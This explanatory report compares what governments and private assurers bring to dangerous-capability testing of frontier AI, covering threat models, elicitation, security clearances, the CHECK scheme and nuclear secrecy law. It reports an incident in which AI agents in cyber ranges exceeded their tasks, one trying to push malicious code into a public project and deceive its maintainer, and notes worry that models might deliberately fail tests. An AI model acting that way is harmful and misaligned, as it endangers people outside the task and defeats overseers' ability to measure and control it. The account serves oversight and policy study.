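# What governments can bring to frontier AI testing that private assurers lack

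## What a dangerous-capability test needs, and who runs such tests

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause it by acting on its own. Testers look mainly at chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and loss of human control over the system. They test frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and run many of the tests in house, but they also let outsiders test, often before release. Some of these outsiders work for governments, and others work for private assurers, which are companies and non-profits that test or audit AI systems they did not build.

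The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the first state body for this work, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. In AISI's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers argued that private bodies could not do all of this testing because part of it needs knowledge that only a state holds. If they are right, a developer can get some tests only by handing an unreleased model to a government.

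### One test from start to finish

The most useful public description of the work is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI's staff wrote in its first year. The timings in it may be out of date, but the order of work it describes probably still applies.

Testers start with a threat model, a stated account of who might do harm, by what steps, and which step the AI model could make easier. For example, a criminal with modest skills who wants to break into a water company's control network has to find a weakness in the company's software, write code that exploits it, move from the first machine to the ones that run the pumps, and stay hidden long enough to do damage. The testers have to work out where such people usually fail, because a model adds much more danger by getting a beginner past that step than by helping with a step anyone can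 manage.

Testers need a threat model before they start testing, and AISI found that detailed threat models often require highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might take them. A firm can read published reports of past attacks, but an intelligence agency may also know which groups are trying to carry out attacks now and what has been stopping them. Mistakes in the threat model carry through to the final assessment. Devin Lynch, a former cyber policy director at the White House, wrote in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that capability assessments "are only as good as the threat models behind them".

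Next, the testers turn each step into tasks that a model, or a person using one, can attempt. AISI uses four kinds. The cheapest are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Agent tasks give the model software tools and leave it to work through many steps alone. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists question the model to probe how far it will help with a given scenario or goal. Human uplift studies measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. In a hypothetical example, if 20% of beginners complete a laboratory exercise with internet search alone and 35% do so with the model as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

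Uplift studies are slow, and the methods are still unsettled. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced draft guidance on them only on 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.)

Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so they rely on proxy tests, which are harmless or less sensitive tasks that need similar skills. The results are useful only to the extent that the skills really are similar, so AISI gathers evidence for each proxy and checks it with specialists in the field. Secret knowledge can matter here too, because people who know a weapons procedure are best placed to judge whether a harmless procedure resembles it. Few people have that knowledge, and most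 of them have worked for a state.

Tests also need to be broad, because AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another. Testers can therefore infer little about one area from a poor score in another. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. One of their measures was ExploitBench, a set of tasks that give the model a software vulnerability and require it to build a complete, working exploit. ExploitBench covers the second of the four steps in the water-company example.

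Testers also need the model itself, and for an unreleased one they need its developer's permission. Which version they get matters as much as when they get it. Developers put safeguards around their models, meaning refusals, filters and monitoring that block misuse. From a refusal, a tester learns about the safeguard but not whether the model could have done the task. AISI therefore wants both the version that customers will use and a "helpful only" version without the training to refuse. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), to talk to the company's own evaluators, and to have a guarantee that the company will not log the test questions. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, developers also frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. This access requires the developer's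 trust but no secret knowledge, and a developer could in principle trust a firm as well as a ministry.

Permission matters less for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. So a firm that no developer trusts with access can still measure roughly what frontier models could do half a year ago, but it cannot warn anyone about a model that has yet to be released.

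A model's first answers usually understate what it can do, so testers try to draw out its best performance, a stage they call elicitation. They reword prompts, adjust settings, fine-tune the model, break any remaining safeguards, and build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools such as internet access and feeds the results back to it. Computing power and good engineers matter most at this stage. In its first year, AISI admitted it was still far from being able to claim that it could match what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. A tester may have only a fortnight to do work on which an attacker can spend months. AISI also worried that future models might fail tests on purpose. Testers who tune their methods on the same tasks they later score will overstate the model's ability, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

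Realistic test conditions create hazards. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents with internet access acted against real people. It could resume most testing only around 1 October 2026, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

Scoring is simple when a task has a clear end point, such as finding the flag in a hacking challenge. Open-ended answers are harder to mark but more informative. Experts write a rubric of what a correct answer must contain, a second language model marks the answers against it, and the testers compare its marks with those of human experts. In a sensitive field, the rubric is also sensitive because a good one amounts to a list of what an attacker has to get right.

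Testers also need baselines, meaning scores on the same tasks from experts, beginners or earlier models. They need enough attempts to estimate success rates precisely, too. NIST published the ExploitBench success rates with 95% confidence intervals. For a hypothetical model that succeeds in 30 of 50 independent attempts, the success rate is 60%, but the interval runs from about 46% to 74%, which is wide enough to hide a real difference between two models.

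Last, someone has to decide what the score means. AISI aims to set capability thresholds in advance, defining which abilities should trigger precautions, how to test for each one, and what results count as crossing the threshold. A 60% success rate at building exploits is alarming if the difficulty of writing them is what stops most criminals from hacking water companies, but fairly unimportant if criminals can already buy exploits cheaply. Interpreting the score therefore depends on the threat model, including any secret knowledge behind it.

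AISI thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe, and DSIT said at the institute's founding that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. Governments can also keep their testing standards secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

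All of this may have to fit into the few weeks before a release. AISI's early approach was to prepare in advance and then test at up to three levels of effort, and a well-run firm could copy all of it. AISI wrote and reviewed its tests, and even the draft reports, before the model arrived. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. If they found something worrying, AISI added manual elicitation and some expert red teaming, which took another week or two. After a marked jump in ability, it could go on to full red teaming and uplift studies, which took several weeks.

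### The government testers

AISI is a directorate of DSIT and has no regulatory powers. It tests AI models for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyber attacks, for the ability to act without human oversight, and for weak safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026), an assessment of AISI, notes that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software.

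CAISI has a new name. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By 12 October, Reuters was calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). It published most of its testing under the older abbreviation, which remains more familiar.

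According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. For other evaluations, it coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that TRAINS, a cross-government task force, can take part and can test in classified settings. CAISI has stopped publishing its research and now reports informally to the White House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

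The National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps to defend government networks, runs a Super Intelligence Security Center. In October 2026 the NSA joined CAISI and the US civilian cyber-security agency, CISA, in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing.

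Other countries also have institutes. The UK and the US belong to a network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network completed its first guide to good testing practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The private testers and the assurance market

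Only a handful of private organisations specialise in testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. METR, an American non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for deception, such as models hiding their aims from testers. SecureBio, another American non-profit, works on biological risks, and Irregular, a commercial firm, tests what models can do in cyber attacks.

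Larger technology companies have begun to contribute too. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry, one of the fields in which governments say they are indispensable. But Scale did the work through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026), so DualChem is weak evidence that a firm could develop such a benchmark without a government.

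These specialists are a small part of the AI assurance industry, which covers any service that measures or checks whether an AI system deserves trust. Most of the demand comes from ordinary companies that want to know whether a hiring tool is biased or a product works as advertised. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), DSIT counted about 524 companies in the UK market, with an estimated 12,500 employees and output of about £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. These appear to be the latest official figures as of December 2026.

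The count of 524 overstates the number of independent assurers because it includes companies that check their own systems. DSIT acknowledged that third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the market. In an earlier estimate, from November 2024, it counted 161 UK-based assurance firms.

No official figure seems to separate frontier testing from the rest of AI assurance, but it can only be a small part. DSIT's example of an assurance service is the British Standards Institution's checking of algorithms and datasets using an international standard on bias. DSIT expected assurers to need skills in machine learning, law, governance and standards, but did not list virology or exploit writing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the cluster of organisations around AISI, including Apollo Research and the London firm Faculty AI, with creating 12,500 jobs. That figure is DSIT's estimate for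 the whole assurance sector, and very few of those people can ever have worked with an unreleased frontier model.

DSIT identified four barriers to the assurance market's growth: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad, and existing certificates of competence do not come from organisations accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Firms struggle to find people with the full range of skills. Assurers lack information because the companies they audit fear for their commercial secrets or security. The UK also has few places where assurers and developers can work on new methods together. All four barriers are harder to overcome for a firm that wants to test frontier models. It needs people with rarer skills and must ask developers for their most valuable asset.

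The government's response so far is modest. DSIT chose to build a profession first, through a code of ethics and a skills framework, and judged the market too immature for whole firms to be accredited. *One year on* (2026), from the trade association techUK, reports that BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs the consortium in charge of this work. The government also has an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, whose remit includes the risks of highly capable AI. According to techUK, AISI and the National Physical Laboratory lead the measurement side of the programme, so the state's own frontier tester is helping to equip the private market.

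### The claim that only governments can do it

DSIT argued in 2023 that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" because such tests require access to very sensitive knowledge.

This is hard to defend if taken literally. CAISI's main job is to lead evaluations of national-security risks that use no classified information, meaning information that a government protects by law and shows only to cleared people who need it for their work. The US government evidently thinks much of this work can be done without it. Staff at the AI Security Institute were more careful than its founders. When they listed the benefits of independent testing, they credited most of them to governments and other third parties alike. The one benefit they reserved for state bodies was a special ability to bring information to bear on national-security risks.

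DSIT's reason also doesn't show that civil servants must run the tests. If a test depends on sensitive knowledge, the people who run it must have that knowledge, but governments already clear private contractors' staff to see secrets. The founding paper also said that few private organisations were then evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most such testing took place inside the developers. That was a fair description of 2023, but money and time can fix a shortage of testers.

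One developer, Microsoft, has since supported this claim. In May 2026 it signed agreements with both AISI and CAISI. Its announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, said that testing for national-security and large-scale public-safety risks must be a joint effort with governments, and that the expertise this testing depends on is "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, also said technology companies could not conduct such evaluations on their own.

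This is a notable concession from a company with Microsoft's resources, though it is also what one would expect a company to write on the day it announces a partnership. The statement compares governments with a developer, so it leaves open whether a specialist firm with security-cleared staff could supply the same expertise.

A dangerous-capability test can require secret knowledge, cleared staff, computing power and access to models. Governments may have an advantage over private assurers in some of these but not others.

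A government's capability matters to a test only if the result would differ without it. A classified report might change the verdict by changing the threat model, the choice of proxy or the threshold. It might also confirm what a good microbiologist would have written anyway, in which case the government's access to it is no reason to avoid using a firm.

A private firm can buy the computing time a test needs, and a government can grant it security clearances, on conditions. But the government may refuse to share some knowledge with any outsider.

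A firm that depends on a clearance or a developer's goodwill for access can lose either. Governments can lose access too. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days.

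## Security clearances and secure premises

A security clearance is a government's decision, after background checks, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Civil servants hold clearances, and so do many employees of private companies, including some whose job is to test government computer systems. But a company cannot clear itself, so it must first find a government, or a company already working for one, that wants its help. For a private assurer, this is a bigger obstacle than the background checks.

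### How the UK clears a person

The UK sorts its information into three classes, which the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* defines by the harm a leak would do. Most information is OFFICIAL, and losing it would cause moderate damage at worst. A leak of SECRET material could threaten someone's life or harm the country's security or foreign relations. A leak of TOP SECRET material could lead to deaths or do "exceptionally grave damage" to British forces.

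Different levels of vetting open different classes. The main ones, from the official guidance *National security vetting* (updated in September 2024), are these:

| Level | What it opens | Main checks | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL; SECRET only exceptionally and under supervision | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None stated |
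| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Posts near people or places at risk, or with material useful to terrorists | BPSS plus a questionnaire, spent convictions and MI5 records | After 10 years (5 for contractors without facility clearance) |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular, unsupervised SECRET; occasional, supervised TOP SECRET | CTC checks plus credit and financial history | After 10 years (7 for contractors without facility clearance) |
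| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular, unsupervised TOP SECRET | SC checks plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | After 7 years |

BPSS is a pre-employment check that the employer carries out and is not a formal clearance. Enhanced versions of SC and DV exist for a small number of posts.

According to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a sponsor, usually a human resources officer or a company's security controller, confirms that the job needs a clearance and opens the application. The applicant then fills in a questionnaire, and UK Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, checks the answers against crime and security databases and credit records. A DV interview usually lasts about three hours and covers family, money, drugs, politics and foreign travel. An employee or contractor who fails can appeal, first inside the organisation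 and then to an independent panel.

UK Security Vetting returns any clearance application that lacks a registered sponsor. A department's security authority, or the security controller of a company that is already cleared, must approve each sponsor's account. The sponsoring authority also owns the clearance, so a tester who leaves AISI for a private firm cannot automatically take it with them. The new employer can request a transfer, but only if it has a post that requires the clearance.

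Residence is often a harder condition to meet than nationality. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI can hire almost all nationalities for technical jobs, but CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and DV at least ten. Some AISI job advertisements ask for five years for SC. A shorter stay is not an automatic bar, according to Senedd Research's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020), but the checks must find enough information to give the required assurance. A machine-learning researcher who moved to London three years ago could probably join AISI but could not normally get DV there or at a private firm.

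AISI does not require a high clearance for every role, and according to its careers page, some roles need no vetting. An older advertisement for its cyber team, *Expression of Interest*, required only BPSS, with a strong preference for people eligible for CTC and higher levels for some roles. An advertisement for a manager in its chemical and biological team, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, required SC, with DV possible later. Job advertisements are weak evidence of which staff see which material, but these suggest that much of the state's own testing is done without top-level clearances, and that chemistry and biology work depends on them more than general cyber work does.

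### How long it takes

The British government does not publish detailed figures on how long vetting now takes. When an MP asked in April 2026 for the longest recent waits, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (*Defence*, 2026) declined to give them, citing national security, and said only that UK Security Vetting was meeting its targets.

UK Security Vetting's most recent public targets were to finish 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (National Audit Office, 2023), which gives these targets, found the service missing them badly. It completed only 7% of DV cases on time in April 2022 and 54% in November 2022. *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (Jarvis, 2025) reports that the service was meeting all its targets by November 2025. It refers to the targets in a parliamentary committee's report,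 which are probably the same. The Institute for Government still warns that DV can take more than six months.

US clearance times are published more openly and are much longer. In the first quarter of the 2026 financial year (October to December 2025), contractors' employees waited 156 days for a Secret clearance and 227 days for Top Secret. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) took these figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles industry clearances. They exclude the slowest 10% of cases.

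A pre-release test is over long before that. An SC application that met the 25-day target would take nearly as long as AISI's automated tests and first manual work, which could last four weeks. A DV application would take longer than even an uplift study. With a 227-day wait, an American who applied for Top Secret clearance on the day of a model's release would get it seven and a half months later. By then, judging by AISI's comparison of open and closed models, anyone could download a model about as good at cyber tasks.

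A private assurer needs cleared staff on its payroll before it knows which model they will test. AISI does too, but it can sponsor people for clearance as it hires them, whereas a private firm needs a reason for the clearance that the government will accept.

### How a company gets cleared

To keep material classified SECRET or above on its own premises, a firm needs a Facility Security Clearance (FSC), which is the government's approval for a particular site. If its staff read such material only in government buildings, they need personal clearances but the firm does not need an FSC. The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) states that "Suppliers cannot request FSC."

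A firm needs a sponsor to get facility clearance. The sponsor can be a British department or agency, a company that already has facility clearance and wants to subcontract classified work with the government's agreement, a foreign government that has a security agreement with the UK, or an international organisation such as NATO. An AI developer qualifies only if it is itself a cleared contractor. If a developer without clearance hired a London firm to test whether an unreleased model could help build a weapon, that contract would not get the firm cleared. DSIT, as a government department, could sponsor the same firm, but it would need to give the firm classified work to do at the firm's own site.

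Once a sponsor has chosen a supplier, the company fills in a form, officials check its reliability with outside organisations, and a security adviser inspects the site and lists the improvements it needs. For Ministry of Defence work, the company cannot be given the contract until the site is cleared. There is no fee, but the company pays for any building work and new equipment. It must also put a board member in charge of security and appoint an employee to manage it day to day. Both must be British and vetted. Inspectors return every two years if the site holds SECRET material and every year if it holds TOP SECRET.

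Ownership rules may cause AI testing firms more trouble than physical security requirements. The company must be registered in the UK, and at least half of its board must be British nationals living in the UK. It must report board changes and any deal that would raise a foreign investor's stake to 5% or more, and officials judge whether foreign owners could influence classified work. METR and SecureBio, both American, would presumably each need a British company with its own board. A London start-up with American investors might qualify, but each new funding round could bring another review.

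The government does try not to shut out companies that lack clearance. The Ministry of Defence forbids its buyers to favour companies that already have facility clearance. UK Security Vetting tells companies that they can bid for government work without any clearance, and that vetting is requested during the contract process. Dstl, the government's defence science laboratory, begins to sponsor a site after it has picked the supplier. A private assurer can therefore win its first classified contract without a clearance, but it still needs a government customer.

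Two lesser routes let companies clear staff without a secure site. The Industry Personnel Security Assurance scheme lets a company apply for the right to sponsor its own workers' vetting. The *IPSA Policy* (2021) does not require the company to hold secrets on its premises, but it limits the scheme to companies that must supply vetted workers for government contracts or certain international defence contracts. The defence and aerospace trade body ADS (2025) can also sponsor vetting for its member companies, case by case, and the first reason it lists for needing a clearance is having won a contract that requires one. Both routes spare a small firm much of the expense, but a firm whose only clients are AI developers would probably struggle to use either.

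The US has a similar system, the National Industrial Security Program. A company cannot apply by itself there either. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and it has to need classified information for its work. The American rule is stricter in that a company generally needs a facility clearance before its employees can hold clearances, even if it keeps no classified material on its own site. There are three levels of clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, which rules out many of the foreign researchers who work in AI.

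### A working model: the CHECK scheme

Private companies have done cleared security testing for the British state for years. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into a computer system with an attacker's tools so that its owner can fix the weaknesses they find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a scheme called CHECK for the most sensitive customers. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* explains that CHECK-approved companies test the systems of central government, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure.

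The NCSC decides which companies to admit. It opens applications from time to time, according to The Cyber Scheme, a body that examines testers. Each applicant must supply two recent test reports by its proposed team leader and hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a certificate that its own systems meet a basic security standard. The NCSC checks the company and its officers for relevant criminal convictions, checks the company's credit rating, and may carry out its own background security checks.

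The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to have at least SC clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, which is "Practitioner" for team members and the more senior "Principal" for team leaders. Only testers registered with the NCSC can take part in a CHECK test, and the customer can insist on a higher clearance. GCHQ sponsors some testers' clearances and other bodies sponsor the rest, so the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) tells customers to confirm for themselves that each clearance is valid.

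To keep its approval, a company has to do CHECK tests regularly, report to the NCSC every year and send its team leaders to at least two NCSC events a year. The NCSC randomly samples its work and can exclude a company if background checks turn up a problem. Team leaders can also lose CHECK status for poor reports, according to *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, a blog post from Pen Test Partners, a member company. A company needs at least one team leader to join, so a small one could probably get into difficulty if its only leader resigned or lost clearance.

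These companies work on classified systems. They must send the NCSC their reports on systems below SECRET. For systems at SECRET and above, customers keep the reports and show them to the NCSC on request, which implies that private testers work at those levels too.

CHECK is good evidence that private employees can do secret technical work. A government could set up a similar scheme for AI models, with officials approving the firms, setting the method and sampling the results. But CHECK is a weaker model for giving testers the knowledge they need. A network's owner gives CHECK testers the system's plans and agrees with them which attackers to imitate, whereas a firm testing a frontier model for weapons risks may need a secret threat model that the developer paying for the test has never seen. The NCSC also warns buyers that it has not assessed CHECK companies' ability to analyse specialist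 equipment such as industrial control systems. It would have to write new standards for AI testing before its approval gave developers much evidence that a firm could test AI models well.

### What a clearance does not give

DV clearance does not entitle someone to see all TOP SECRET material, because the need-to-know rule applies at every level. The Ministry of Defence requires a visitor who wants to see classified material at a cleared company to have the right clearance, a need to know, and prior approval from the authority responsible for releasing the material. A cleared tester at a private firm could get GCHQ's files on ransomware gangs only if someone with authority over the files first agreed that the test required them. The same rule applies to AISI's staff, although a government tester can probably make the case more easily.

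The authorities can also suspend or withdraw a clearance at any time, as UK Security Vetting tells holders. A company that fails to protect classified material risks financial penalties, the end of its contract, the loss of its facility clearance and prosecution.

The limits on what a cleared tester can say afterwards may reduce the value of a test more. Classified contracts cover information that a company produces as well as information it receives, and the company may share either only with people who are cleared, need to know it and have authority to work on it. Suppose a firm learns from a secret report which step stopped a terrorist group from making a weapon, and then finds that a model can help with that step. The firm could not publish the details, or explain them to the developer's engineers unless they met all three conditions. It might be able to tell the engineers only that the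 model had failed, so they would have to design a safeguard without knowing what it should block.

A government tester who relies on the same report is just as bound by secrecy, so moving the work into AISI does not remove the problem. But the state has an advantage in its power to release information. Government departments own the classified material they give to suppliers and the material suppliers create from it. They can write a harmless version for the developer, or sponsor clearances for some of its engineers. A private firm has to ask the government to do these things, even if the firm holds a clearance.

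Firms also cannot advertise a facility clearance. They may reveal it only to government staff and other cleared suppliers, because publicity could make the site a target. Most AI companies therefore could not find out which assurers have secure sites, and outsiders cannot count how many AI testing firms have one. Buyers can identify CHECK members more easily, because member companies have to put the CHECK logo on their reports.

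### Keeping secrets in and keeping a model in

Facility clearance protects classified material from spies and careless employees. Testers of AI agents also have to stop the agents from doing harm outside the test. They usually run the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and decide which outside systems the agents can reach.

Officials can test a model on a classified network with no connection to the internet, as the US did when it tested Anthropic's Claude in a top secret environment. But real attackers use the internet, and an agent that cannot download ordinary software tools may score lower than it would if attackers were using it. Testers who want a realistic result therefore have a reason to connect the agent to the internet, and physical security will not stop what it then sends over that connection.

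AISI had this problem in July 2026. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

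Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (about 3%). These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Some of the task instructions contained mistakes that led the agent to think it could succeed only by going out of bounds. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

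The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. The team then stopped every run within about an hour. The agents had acted through a connection that AISI had left open, and none had broken out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. Nobody was using tools built to monitor the tests as they ran. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and conceded that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. None of the causes AISI identified involved vetting or the protection of secrets, and stricter clearances would not have prevented the incident.

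State testers can therefore fail at containment even when they have good access, skilled staff and a security team. Private organisations have failed too. CyberScoop compared the case with earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents also acted on the real internet while trying to solve a challenge. Disclosures from three organisations are too few to show whether governments or companies test more safely, especially as an organisation with poor monitoring might not notice its own incidents.

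After the incident, AISI began to build finer network controls into its cyber ranges and stopped allowing internet access there by default, so its testers must now justify each connection. It is adding live monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions, along with checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also began to search its past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. A private firm could do all of this without a clearance or a government sponsor. AISI planned to bring in METR, one of the private assurers, for an independent review of what went wrong.

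## Secret and restricted knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Classified knowledge should give governments the largest advantage over private assurers when they test AI models for nuclear weapons risks and the smallest for biological ones, and the tests made public so far mostly fit this pattern. Governments have guarded the design of nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and US law treats that knowledge as secret even when a private person works it out alone. Much of the chemistry behind chemical weapons has been published, and the law mainly controls the substances. Biology is the most open of the three fields, because most of the scientists who study dangerous pathogens work in universities, hospitals and companies, and publish what they find.

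### Nuclear weapons and the law

The US has a separate legal category for nuclear secrets, called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The category covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only information that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

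Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person is an undergraduate who has never seen a secret document. Most other secrets become classified only when an official decides to classify them. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, risks a fine and prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop them in advance.

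In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. Government lawyers accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it set out concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

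The government's argument applies readily to language models, because people use them to combine scattered public facts. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would treat a model's instructions for a bomb as Restricted Data, even if every fact in them was public. They think the rule could also cover an open model's weights if users could extract the information from them. Few assurers would want to become the test case, even though one preliminary injunction from 1979 is weak evidence of what a court would do now.

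A non-profit that wants to test whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon needs hard questions and an answer key. If the questions are good, the key probably contains Restricted Data, and the model's answers may too. The non-profit would then be storing nuclear secrets on ordinary office computers. It would also struggle to tell which information the law restricts, because the government's detailed classification guides are often classified themselves.

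Only the government can lift the restriction. The statute, as published by govinfo, requires officials to keep reviewing which data they can safely release. If data mainly concerns the military use of atomic weapons, the nuclear authorities and the Department of Defense must agree on its release, and the president settles any disagreement.

British law is less sweeping. Section 11 of the *Atomic Energy Act 1946* makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly pass on information about plant for producing or using atomic energy without a minister's consent. The minister must consent if the information is not important for defence, and the offence does not cover information that is already lawfully public. The *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* sets a maximum of seven years in prison for disclosures that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or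 nuclear material, if the person intended to prejudice that security or was reckless about doing so. Section 80 of the same Act lets ministers prohibit disclosures about uranium enrichment.

None of these provisions deals directly with bomb design. British weapon designs fall mainly under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes damaging disclosures about defence a crime for present and former officials and government contractors. A London firm with no government connections therefore has somewhat more legal room than an American one to write nuclear test questions from published physics. It gains little from this freedom, because the 1989 Act restricts what the people qualified to judge the questions can tell it.

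Private employees can have access to nuclear secrets. Companies and universities run the US weapons laboratories under government contract, and a private consortium ran Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment until 2021. Their employees design and maintain warheads. A government could in principle hire a firm with security clearance to test AI models against the same knowledge.

### How US nuclear officials tested Claude

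The best-documented case of secret knowledge being used in an AI test involves Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear stockpile. NNSA leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to *AI*, the department's web page on its national-security work.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. They worked in a top secret environment that Anthropic prepared with its cloud supplier, Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. The pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Its main advantage was presumably that officials could ask the model secret questions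 without Anthropic seeing them.

Anthropic did not disclose what the officials found, so outsiders cannot tell whether secret knowledge led the officials to a different conclusion about either model than a physicist working from textbooks would have reached.

After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic moved from measuring the risk to guarding against it. According to Anthropic, NNSA officials used their red teaming results to write a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's staff. The company then used it to build a classifier, software that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email.

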